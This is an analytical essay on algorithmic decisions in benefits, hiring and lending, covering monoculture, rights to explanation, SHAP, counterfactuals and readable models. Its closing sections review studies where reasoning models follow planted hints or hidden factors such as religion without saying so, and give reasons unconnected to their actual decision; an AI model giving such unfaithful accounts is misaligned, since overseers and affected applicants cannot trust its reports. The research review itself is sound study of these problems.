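Suppose the training data include only a few graduates of a certain college, all of whom happened to be bad employees. A model may learn to reject everyone from that college. If only one employer uses the model, the graduates can apply elsewhere, but if the whole sector uses it, every employer in the sector would reject them. It might not help for employers to buy from different vendors if the vendors train their models on the same data.

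Creel and Hellman think exclusion on this scale needs a justification because it limits people's freedom and the lives they can choose. A system that relies on an accident in its data has no such justification. Even an accurate system may lack a sufficient one, since its accuracy shows only that it helps the companies that use it.

This position leaves it unclear who has wronged the graduate. The first employer does the same thing in both cases, so it would be odd if that employer began to wrong her when its competitors bought the same software. Creel and Hellman can reply that the fault lies in the whole arrangement. They would have the state stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, for example. But this reply does not give the graduate a claim against any particular employer.

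If a private lender refuses Ana a $2,000 loan for a foolish reason, Creel and Hellman would say that it has not wronged her, as long as other lenders judge her differently. They would not have to say the same about the benefits office that refused her, because they make an exception where a person has some other right that makes arbitrariness matter, and benefits law entitles Ana to her payments if she meets its conditions. The office also may not choose its own aims. No other office can pay her, so a single refusal excludes her completely.

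American law mostly draws the same line, since it requires rational decisions from government but not from companies in general. Even when a lender must state its reasons, the law does not require those reasons to be good.

### Reasons owed whatever the scale

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think that employers and lenders owe people more than this. Their argument begins with bureaucracies, which rarely leave hiring, credit and admissions decisions to one person's judgment. Institutions adopted formal rules and divided up responsibilities partly because individuals decide inconsistently and for poor reasons. They also added procedures to check that officials use relevant information and to let people challenge the result.

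Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that a learned system usually replaces a bureaucracy rather than a mind. This is their answer to defenders of learned systems, who often say that human minds are opaque too. Institutions require officials to give reasons because nobody can observe an official's reasoning directly. A company that drops this requirement when it installs a model has removed a safeguard, even if the model is no more opaque than the official was.

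They also think that when the stakes are high, respect for the people affected places some burden of justification on the decision-maker. A lender that decided by coin toss would fail to take its applicants seriously, and letting them try another lender would do little to change that. This resembles the purple-shoelace applicant's answer to Creel and Hellman. Since the lender has to justify its scheme for making decisions, it could meet much of the burden with system-level reasons.

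In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh defends a right that covers some private institutions as well as public ones. She bases it on "informed self-advocacy", which includes the ability to influence rules, plan around them and hold decision-makers to account. People need this ability in hierarchical institutions they cannot realistically avoid. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for a number of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had grounds for one.

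The explanation she proposes would describe the system's main rules and the reasons for them, but would not have to trace how the system reached a particular output. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly across the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Anyone who knew the general method could see the problem. Ana would benefit in the same way if her office could tell her that its model treats all income on a March form as March earnings, but the office may not know whether the model does.

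In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg reply that such a right is usually unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a general right. If they are right, an agency might help claimants like Ana more by checking payroll records than by describing its model.

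Like Creel and Hellman's argument, Vredenburgh's depends on people's inability to go elsewhere. But she asks whether people can avoid a kind of institution, while Creel and Hellman ask whether the same person keeps being refused. She leaves open how far the right to explanation she defends extends to decisions in the labor market. Some laws grant part of this right. British employers, for example, must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks.

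### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines whether shared software causes the same people to be rejected repeatedly. It uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers were then unlikely to consider them.

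Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none, although this group had only 522 members, so the figure represents about 20 people. For comparison, if every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the shares would have been

0.418⁴ ≈ 3% and 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%.

This comparison is rough because some positions had more rejections than others. Bommasani and colleagues accounted for this difference and still found that significantly more people were rejected everywhere than would be expected by chance.

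Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Some employers also shared a model, so a person who applied to two of them got the same score from both. But people who get a job usually stop applying, so those who reached ten applications may have been unusually weak candidates. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted job performance.

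Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the excess of such rejections in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor. However, the earlier researchers designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and competent employers would often reject the same weak ones even if they shared no software. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the excess was due to the shared vendor.

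A simulation avoided the problem that applicants choose whether to keep applying. The researchers took 939 randomly chosen applicants and had pymetrics score each of them with 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

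The law barely addresses this kind of exclusion. US discrimination law may help if the rejected people share a protected characteristic such as race, but many will not. Regulators also examine employers one at a time, using data that cannot show whether the same person was rejected elsewhere. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, but the duties described so far concern how a system works and is used, and do not limit how many employers may rely on it.

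### If the number of jobs is fixed

Even if shared software leads employers to reject many of the same people, it may not leave more people unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people go without a job whatever software employers use. If all employers rank candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. A candidate rejected by one employer may therefore be hired by the next.

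They illustrate this with three candidates and two employers, each with one job. If the employers share a ranking and all 6 possible rankings are equally likely, candidate C is last in 2 of them and so gets no job one time in three. If each employer has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12 of them, which is again one in three.

Separate systems do not necessarily give everyone a turn over time, either. Suppose one employer ranks the candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top candidate. A and C get the jobs. If both rankings are reversed the next year, A and C get the jobs again, and B is still unemployed.

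This is a good reply where the number of places is fixed, but a lender can usually lend to everyone above its cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a shared system leaves more people without a job if cut-offs are fixed, but they object that this assumes employers would create more jobs if they used different systems. That objection has less force for lending, so Creel and Hellman's argument is stronger for lenders than for employers, although they treat the two together.

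### Lotteries between models

Creel and Hellman suggest that a company keep several equally good models and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose that 60 of 100 equally accurate credit models would refuse Ana's loan. If ten lenders all use the same one of those 60, all ten refuse her. If each lender instead picks one of the 100 at random, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Each decision becomes more random, but she is much more likely to be accepted by at least one lender. A lender that accepts her can still give a reason, because the model it picked rated her a good risk.

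The lenders might object, because someone whom 95 of the 100 models would refuse could also apply to all ten lenders and have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one acceptance. On any single application, picking a model at random is as accurate on average as using the same one every time. But people who shop around will find the lenders whose models are wrong in their favor. Lenders might respond by raising their cut-offs, which would undo some of the benefit to Ana.

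A different argument for randomness applies to goods that are too scarce for everyone who deserves them. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. If doctors always choose the first patient, the second patient's claim counts for nothing, although it is almost as strong. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim, to give the second patient a chance.

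The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims are far apart. In a version of his objection that Jain and colleagues discuss, one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other 1%. If *p* is the higher chance and *q* the lower, and the two add up to 1, the lottery lowers the average chance of survival by

*p* − (*p*² + *q*²) = *q*(*p* − *q*).

The average loss is 0.98 percentage points for both pairs of patients, so Hooker's objection must instead concern the one time in a hundred when a patient who would almost certainly have lived loses the kidney to one who will almost certainly die.

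Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, imagining an agency that could offer job-search help or training to a quarter of unemployed people and wanted to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When the agency chose the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those chosen stayed unemployed that long. When it gave half of the places to the people at highest risk and held a weighted lottery for the other half, the figure fell by only about 0.8 percentage points.

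In a separate simulation with at least three decision-makers, giving up 2% of accuracy in this way led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people whom all of them rejected. This does not contradict Hedden and Raghavan, because in the simulation one person could win a place from every decision-maker, so lotteries spread the places among more people. In a job market, a person who gets several offers normally accepts one, and the other jobs go to someone else.

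Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness requires a lottery when claims are unequal. Perhaps the job should go to the best candidate. They argue that even if the ideal chances were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate for certain would be closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

Some public schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery when places were scarce. A public agency could probably defend a lottery if it announced the method in advance and could explain why it did not rank everyone. Like the Idaho clerk's coin toss, such a lottery would decide only what the agency's other criteria had left open.

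None of this supports a lottery over Ana's benefit. Jain and colleagues would not randomize criminal verdicts, because each defendant's case has to be judged on its own. Ana's entitlement likewise does not depend on the strength of other people's claims. If the office picked one of its 100 models at random, she would have a 40% chance of keeping money she is already legally entitled to. That would resemble the Virginia judge's coin toss, because a payroll record could have settled the matter.

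## What technical explanations of a scoring model show

A payroll record could settle whether the office overpaid Ana, but it would not explain why the model scored her at 0.62. Ana may want that explanation so she can contest a wrong input or learn what would have changed the outcome. A court may want it to determine whether the model used a forbidden factor such as ethnicity, and the public may want the office to justify the rule the model applies.

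Computer scientists have two main ways to explain a single score after the fact. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation, which the Court of Justice suggested for CK, describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Developers can avoid needing either by building a model that people can read.

Suppose the office switches to a model with only two inputs: how many monthly reports a claimant filed late in the past year, and how many times the claimant changed address. Ana filed two reports late, while she was in hospital, and moved once. The new model also scores her at 0.62, and the cut-off is still 0.60.

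### Dividing a score among the inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a formula for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who contributed to it. Computer scientists later applied the formula to models, treating the inputs as the contributors. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the best-known version, SHAP, in 2017.

The method compares Ana with a group of other claimants. To isolate the effect of her two late reports, the software keeps them, gives her the address changes of each person in the group in turn, and averages the scores. If the group is all claimants, the average is 0.45 when the software keeps only her late reports, 0.35 when it keeps only her address change, and 0.30 when it keeps neither.

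The late reports therefore add 0.15 to the score if the software puts them in first (0.45 − 0.30), and 0.27 if it puts them in second (0.62 − 0.35). Shapley's method averages over the possible orders, so the late reports contribute 0.21. The address change likewise contributes 0.11, the average of 0.05 and 0.17. The two contributions add up to 0.32, the amount by which Ana's score exceeds the average.

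For any number of inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average score when only the inputs in *S* have Ana's own values. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Thirty inputs can form more than a billion sets, so software often estimates the result from a sample.

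### How the comparison group changes the reason

The office could instead compare Ana with borderline claimants, who kept their benefits but had fairly high scores. Suppose a typical borderline claimant filed one report late and did not move.

| Inputs taken from Ana's record | Average score, compared with all claimants | Average score, compared with borderline claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |
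| Late reports only | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Address change only | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| **Contribution of late reports** | **0.21** | **0.03** |
| **Contribution of address change** | **0.11** | **0.09** |

The main reason is now the address change. Both calculations are correct. Two late reports are unusual among claimants in general, but borderline claimants also tend to report late, and Ana differs from them mostly in having moved.

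*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that the official commentary on US credit notices describes both kinds of comparison. A lender could therefore choose the principal reason it gives an applicant by choosing which comparison to use.

They used simulated credit records to measure how much the choice of comparison group matters. Their model rejected the riskiest 20% of applicants, and they explained each rejection by comparing the applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. When they replaced those 50 with the just-passing applicants whom the model had sorted most similarly to the rejected applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of rejected applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. When they replaced the trained model with the true formula for risk, the leading reason changed for only about 7%.

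One applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The broad group of just-passing applicants also used 53% on average, but only about half had ever missed a payment by 30 days, so missed payments were the main reason. In the more similar group, everyone had missed payments but average use was only 27%, so card debt became the main reason. An applicant given the first explanation would probably try to catch up on payments, while one given the second would probably pay down a card. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change between the two explanations was unusually large.

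### The smallest change that would have helped

Finding a counterfactual explanation is an optimization problem:

minimize *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) < 0.60.

Here *x* is Ana's record, *x*′ is an altered version of it, *f* is the model, and *d* measures how much the two records differ. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017 with the GDPR in mind.

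With one late report fewer, Ana would have scored 0.58 and kept her benefit. If she had not moved, she would have scored 0.52 and also kept it. To decide which alteration is smaller, the office needs a common scale, for example

*d* = *a* × (change in late reports) + *b* × (change in address changes),

where it counts each change as a positive number. If the office thinks a move is a bigger change than a late report, it sets *b* higher than *a* and tells Ana about the late report. The data cannot determine these weights.

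When Ana was compared with borderline claimants, the address change was the main reason for her score, yet one fewer late report would have saved her benefit. These results are compatible because attribution measures how far each input moves her score away from a group's average, while the counterfactual describes a change that is enough to cross the cut-off.

Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by computer. Common criteria, listed in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), include whether the change reverses the decision, how small it is, how few inputs it alters and whether the altered record is realistic. But the smallest change by the office's measure may not be the easiest for the person. Ana, for example, might have found it very hard to file a report from a hospital bed. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation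 of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) argues for considering how much effort each change would require of the individual, based partly on a study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications.

A counterfactual also describes only how the model behaves. Filing reports on time would lower Ana's score, but it wouldn't make the office any less likely to have overpaid her.

### Models that people can read

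Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. A developer can build a highly interpretable model from the start. For instance, the office could give claimants 2 points for each late report and 3 for each address change, and stop the benefit when a claimant reaches 7. Ana, who has 7 points, can see that one fewer late report would have left her with 5, and anyone can ask the office why moving house should count against a claimant.

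Some readable models are more flexible than a list of points. A small decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions. A generalized additive model has the form

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …,

where each *f* is a curve that the office can print. The curve for late reports might rise steeply up to three reports and then flatten. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, distinguish models that a person can work through from start to finish, such as small trees, from those that people can understand one part at a time, such as additive models.

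Even with a readable model, the "main" reason depends on whom Ana is compared with. She has 3 more points for moving and 2 more for lateness than a borderline claimant who was late once and never moved. If the comparison is instead with someone who was never late but also moved once, she has 4 more points for lateness and none for moving. The choice of comparison matters less here because Ana can see the whole rule.

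The three approaches serve the four purposes to different degrees:

| Purpose | Shapley attribution | Counterfactual explanation | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting an input | Points to entries worth checking | Can show that correcting one entry would be enough | Shows the effect of every entry |
| Changing the outcome | Does not tell her how much an entry must change | Gives at least one change that works for this version of the model | Lets her work out every change that would be enough |
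| Showing that a forbidden factor was not used | Weak evidence, because the result depends on the settings | Shows whether changing that factor alone changes the decision | Shows whether the factor is part of the rule |
| Justifying the rule | Cannot do this | Cannot do this | Lets people examine the rule, but the office still has to defend it |

If an office tried to justify an opaque model by producing an attribution or counterfactual for each of thousands of claimants, these would describe how the model behaved in those cases. Strandburg's worry about how it would treat an unusual claimant next year would remain.

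### Explanations that disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. The typical correlation between the methods' rankings of input importance was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Bilodeau and colleagues then proved that no attribution method can satisfy every property on a short list of desirable ones, so better software cannot remove the conflict entirely.

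But disagreement does not always show that one method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to calculate the same thing, with the same comparison group and the same treatment of missing inputs. Ana's two attributions differ because they compare her with different people.

If two explanations conflict, the office might try to find out which is more faithful, meaning which better reports what in fact produced the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests of faithfulness can also conflict. Two of these tests look at the inputs that an explanation names:

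- Sufficiency: keep only the named inputs. The less the score falls, the better the explanation.
- Comprehensiveness: remove the named inputs. The more the score falls, the better the explanation.

A small change to Ana's case makes them disagree. Suppose the office stores her late reports in two fields that always match, and the model works equally well with either. One explanation names the first of these fields and another names the address change. With the comparison to all claimants, the results are:

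| Input that the explanation names | Fall in score if the office keeps only this input | Fall in score if it removes this input |
|---|---|---|
| First late-report field | 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17 | 0.62 − 0.62 = 0 |
| Address change | 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27 | 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17 |

The late-report field is the better explanation under the sufficiency test but the worse one under the comprehensiveness test, because removing it has no effect while the second field remains.

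Shanklin and colleagues argue that the demand for a faithful explanation leaves several choices open, and that the explanation's purpose should help settle them. They do not conclude that one of the tests is mistaken. They examined a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in credit notices, and found that the rules and purposes of the notices justified some of its choices but not others. Regulators who require "accurate" reasons may therefore need to specify what a lender should compare and how it should measure accuracy.

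### When the office chooses the settings

The duplicate field also changes the Shapley attribution. The two late-report fields now contribute 0.095 each, and the address change, at 0.13, becomes the main reason. The model's scores, Ana's conduct and the comparison group have not changed. Sudjianto and Burakov prevented this problem in their credit data by treating a card's balance, limit and percentage in use as a single input.

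An office that expects a lawsuit could exploit this freedom. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how far ordinary data preparation can change an explanation. They used survey data from Virginia and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important input. When the researchers sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median for its range, age fell to fifth place, although they had not changed the model.

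In other cases, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Merging some racial categories, such as White and Asian, could bring the measured importance of race close to zero. Earlier researchers had manipulated explanations by building a deceptive model or choosing a biased sample of people for comparison. Grouping ages is harder to recognize as manipulation because analysts do it routinely.

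*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared a common form of SHAP with LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs for cases similar to the one in question. Grouping the values of one input changed the predicted class in 0.8% to 5.8% of cases. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the experiment, the SHAP attribution changed a lot while the prediction stayed the same. The relative change was smaller with LIME, but LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers repeated the same calculation, so it was not more reliable.

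The same work proves that for SHAP, grouping an input's values is equivalent to explaining the original model's score for a slightly different person, measured against a comparison group that is also slightly different. If the office rounded Ana's age from 32 to 35, it would be explaining the score of a 35-year-old. The explanation could describe that calculation accurately and still mislead a court about Ana.

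A regulator could make manipulation harder by requiring the office to fix its comparison group, its grouping of inputs and its method in advance, and to use them for everyone. The office could then no longer look for a convenient explanation after Ana complained. It could still choose settings that generally suited it, so an outside auditor would need access to the model to test other settings.

### Looking for a forbidden factor

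Because of these problems, a low SHAP value for race is poor evidence that a model did not use race. Changing only the person's race and rerunning the model is a more direct test, but even if the decision stays the same, the model may have used something closely associated with race. The office's model has no input for ethnicity, so this test could never detect a problem. But if members of one ethnic minority rent more often and so move more often, counting address changes might still put them at a disadvantage.

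*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes altering the stand-ins as well. The auditor sets a job applicant's stand-ins to values typical of the favored group and checks whether the decision would change. The auditor needs a list of stand-ins for this and may miss some. The proposed tool explains its findings by fitting a simple linear model to the hiring system's scores. Its explanations are certain to match that linear model, but the hiring system may combine inputs in ways the linear model leaves out.

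A readable model makes this inquiry easier, because anyone can see that address changes add 3 points. But the list alone doesn't show whether those points go mainly to one ethnic group. To find out, the office needs data on its claimants' ethnicity and on how often it stops each group's benefits.

### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

Even a faithful explanation is useless to Ana or an auditor if it doesn't help them notice that something is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether explanations help users. It notes that many researchers have studied whether attributions are correct, but few have tested whether more correct ones help people understand the model better.

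Explanations need a more demanding test than whether people like them. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants study explanations and then predict what the model will do with new cases. In one version, 242 people saw a deliberately biased model that distinguished huskies from wolves. Anyone relying only on their own knowledge of dogs would predict its answers badly, so good predictions would show that the explanations had revealed something about the bias. A benefits office could run a similar test by asking auditors to pick out claims that the model is likely to get wrong.

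Such tests are uncommon. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* cites a 2021 review of 100 studies of counterfactual explanations, only about 21% of which involved any evaluation by people. So there is little evidence that the explanation the European court suggested for credit assessments would help people like Ana find errors.

Explanations are probably more useful for finding some kinds of error than others. If a clerk had recorded five late reports instead of two, either type of explanation could draw Ana's attention to the entry. If the entries are right but the model ignores something important, she can notice the omission only if the explanation reminds her of the missing fact. A mention of late reports would remind her of the hospital. Nothing in either explanation would remind her of the back wages, because the new model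 does not use income, so she would have had a better chance of noticing that omission under the old model.

People can detect some errors without an explanation of the model. Sarid and Ben-Zvi do not extend their criticism of inscrutable algorithms to systems whose predictions people can verify independently, such as facial recognition, where an official can look at the photograph. In Ana's case, the payroll record allows the same kind of check.

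### How accurate readable models are

If readable models were always as accurate as opaque ones, an agency would have little reason to use an opaque model. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that interpretability requires giving up accuracy, and urged developers to use readable models for important decisions. Later research supports her for many tabular datasets, though opaque models have also improved.

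*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets. Across 68,500 training runs, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues tested seven readable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, like Ana's, and found no stable ranking. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best, so an office that wants the best readable method would have to try several.

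According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), simple scorecards based on logistic regression became the industry standard by the 1990s and remain so in regulated consumer lending. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that a readable model using a small subset of the inputs in data from Lending Club, an online lender, predicted about as well as an opaque model that used all of them.

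Developers can also constrain how an opaque model responds to certain inputs without making the model readable. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, required credit models to follow common sense about some inputs. For example, a higher ratio of debt to income could never lower the estimated risk. He measured the effect on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who defaulted as riskier than a random person who did not. On large datasets, the constraints usually lowered AUC by less than 0.2%. On smaller datasets where they covered many inputs, it fell by around 2% to 3%.

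With such a rule, an office could promise that an extra late report would never count in a claimant's favor. The rule would also exclude some strange reasons for a decision. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, a credit history of more than 24 years counted against the applicant when the comparison was with the broad group. That pattern was real in the simulation because the researchers had built it into the data, so forbidding it would have reduced accuracy somewhat.

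The best evidence for opaque models comes from pretrained models for tables. Their developers train them in advance, and an office can then supply its past claims as examples without training a model of its own. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, created a benchmark of 51 datasets that rates models by how often they beat each other, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. In the October 2026 ratings in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), pretrained models took the top places and linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no and other classification tasks, the leader, TabFM, was 745 points ahead of the best linear entry. A gap of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, so TabFM should win about

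10^(745/400) ≈ 73

times for every loss.

This is strong evidence that the most accurate model for a new dataset will probably be opaque, but not that it will be much more accurate. The ratings depend only on how often a model wins, so a model that is always slightly better can be rated as highly as one that is always much better. The ranking of 38 methods also omitted explainable boosting machines, a strong type of additive model that Erickson and colleagues had tested in 2025.

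Researchers have also made pretrained models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changed the last stage of such a model so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the changed model's accuracy was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original's. Ana's office could use this kind of model to list the past claims that counted most toward her score, and she could object that none of those claimants had been in hospital. But the opaque part of the model still determines which claims count as similar to hers.

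Readable models do worse in some settings. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and lists, though the difference was limited. All of these comparisons also use facts recorded in tables. A list of points could not process the letter from Ana's employer or an X-ray, so the comparisons do not show that a readable model could replace an opaque one for such tasks.

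A small loss of accuracy can affect many people. If the office decides 50,000 claims a year, a loss of one percentage point means 500 more mistakes. But a readable model may help claimants get mistakes corrected, so it could leave fewer people wrongly without benefits even if it is slightly less accurate. The office has to count the errors that remain after claimants have objected, as it must when comparing a model with clerks.

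## Reasons written by language models

A list of points can't read the letter from Ana's employer, but a language model can. Suppose the office gives a language model the benefits rules and has it decide each claim and write to the claimant. Ana sends in the letter, and the model replies:

> Your form shows an income of €3,900 for March, and the limit for your household is €2,000. We have read your employer's letter about back wages. The letter does not say which months the wages were for, so we have counted all of them as income for March. We have therefore stopped your benefit.

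None of the scoring models could have produced this reply, which gives a reason about Ana's own case and responds to what she told the office, as expected under Canadian law. She could answer that reason with a more precise letter. But the language model could have written an equally fluent reply that accepted the back wages. Although it can supply the case-level reasons that an office with an opaque scoring model may lack, it will write such reasons for any decision, so it is unclear whether they are the ones that produced the decision.

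### Reasoning before and after the answer

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and predicts each piece from everything before it. The order of answer and reasons therefore matters. If *x* is Ana's file, *y* the answer and *r* the reasons, the two possible orders are

answer first: *y* ∼ M(*x*), then *r* ∼ M(*x*, *y*)

reasoning first: *r* ∼ M(*x*), then *y* ∼ M(*x*, *r*),

where M is the model and ∼ means that it picks its words partly at random. A rationale that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. In the humanities-grants case, the prompt told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no, so the explanations in the spreadsheets were of this kind.

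Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving the user a shorter answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, but so can material in the case file that the reasoning never mentions, because the model still has the whole file when it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore counts reasoning as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate.

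Reasoning written before an answer may also have no effect on it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that a stronger model can often solve a problem internally and then write a plausible explanation. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed. A current model probably needs little written reasoning for a routine benefits claim, so its reasoning may be least reliable in the cases an office handles most often.

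### Planted hints

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so they often introduce a cause themselves. They add a misleading hint to an exam question and, when the model gives the wrong answer that the hint suggests, check whether it mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The models gave the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, and none of its answers did.

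Ana's letter corresponds to the model's answer. If a clerk had written "probably fraud" in her file, the model might discuss the note in its reasoning but leave it out of the letter. An office that kept only its letters would lose the reasoning, which is better evidence of why the model decided as it did. Judge McMahon's ruling that prompts and outputs belong in the record suggests that the reasoning belongs there too.

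These percentages are inexact. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to decide whether reasoning acknowledged a hint, and they gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the clerk's note might lead the model to a real discrepancy in the payroll record. Reasoning that cited only the discrepancy would leave out part of the cause, but the omission probably wouldn't trouble a court unless Ana's nationality, rather than the note, had made the model look.

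Models also write unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

### Reasons for refusing a loan

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. They called a factor hidden if it changed the approval rate by more than chance would explain and the tested model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

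The loan test added a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the stated reason for rejecting the first was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, while the stated reason for approving the second was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A supervisor who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

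The hiring test found other hidden factors. Several models favored women, or applicants whose names suggested they were Black, by roughly three to five points. But models often did cite the factors that influenced them, which was the usual reason a factor did not count as hidden.

Each model answered each version only once, and language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so a single flipped decision could be chance. The 3.7 points show that religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's decisions in general, but not that it changed the outcome of any particular applicant's loan application.

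### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

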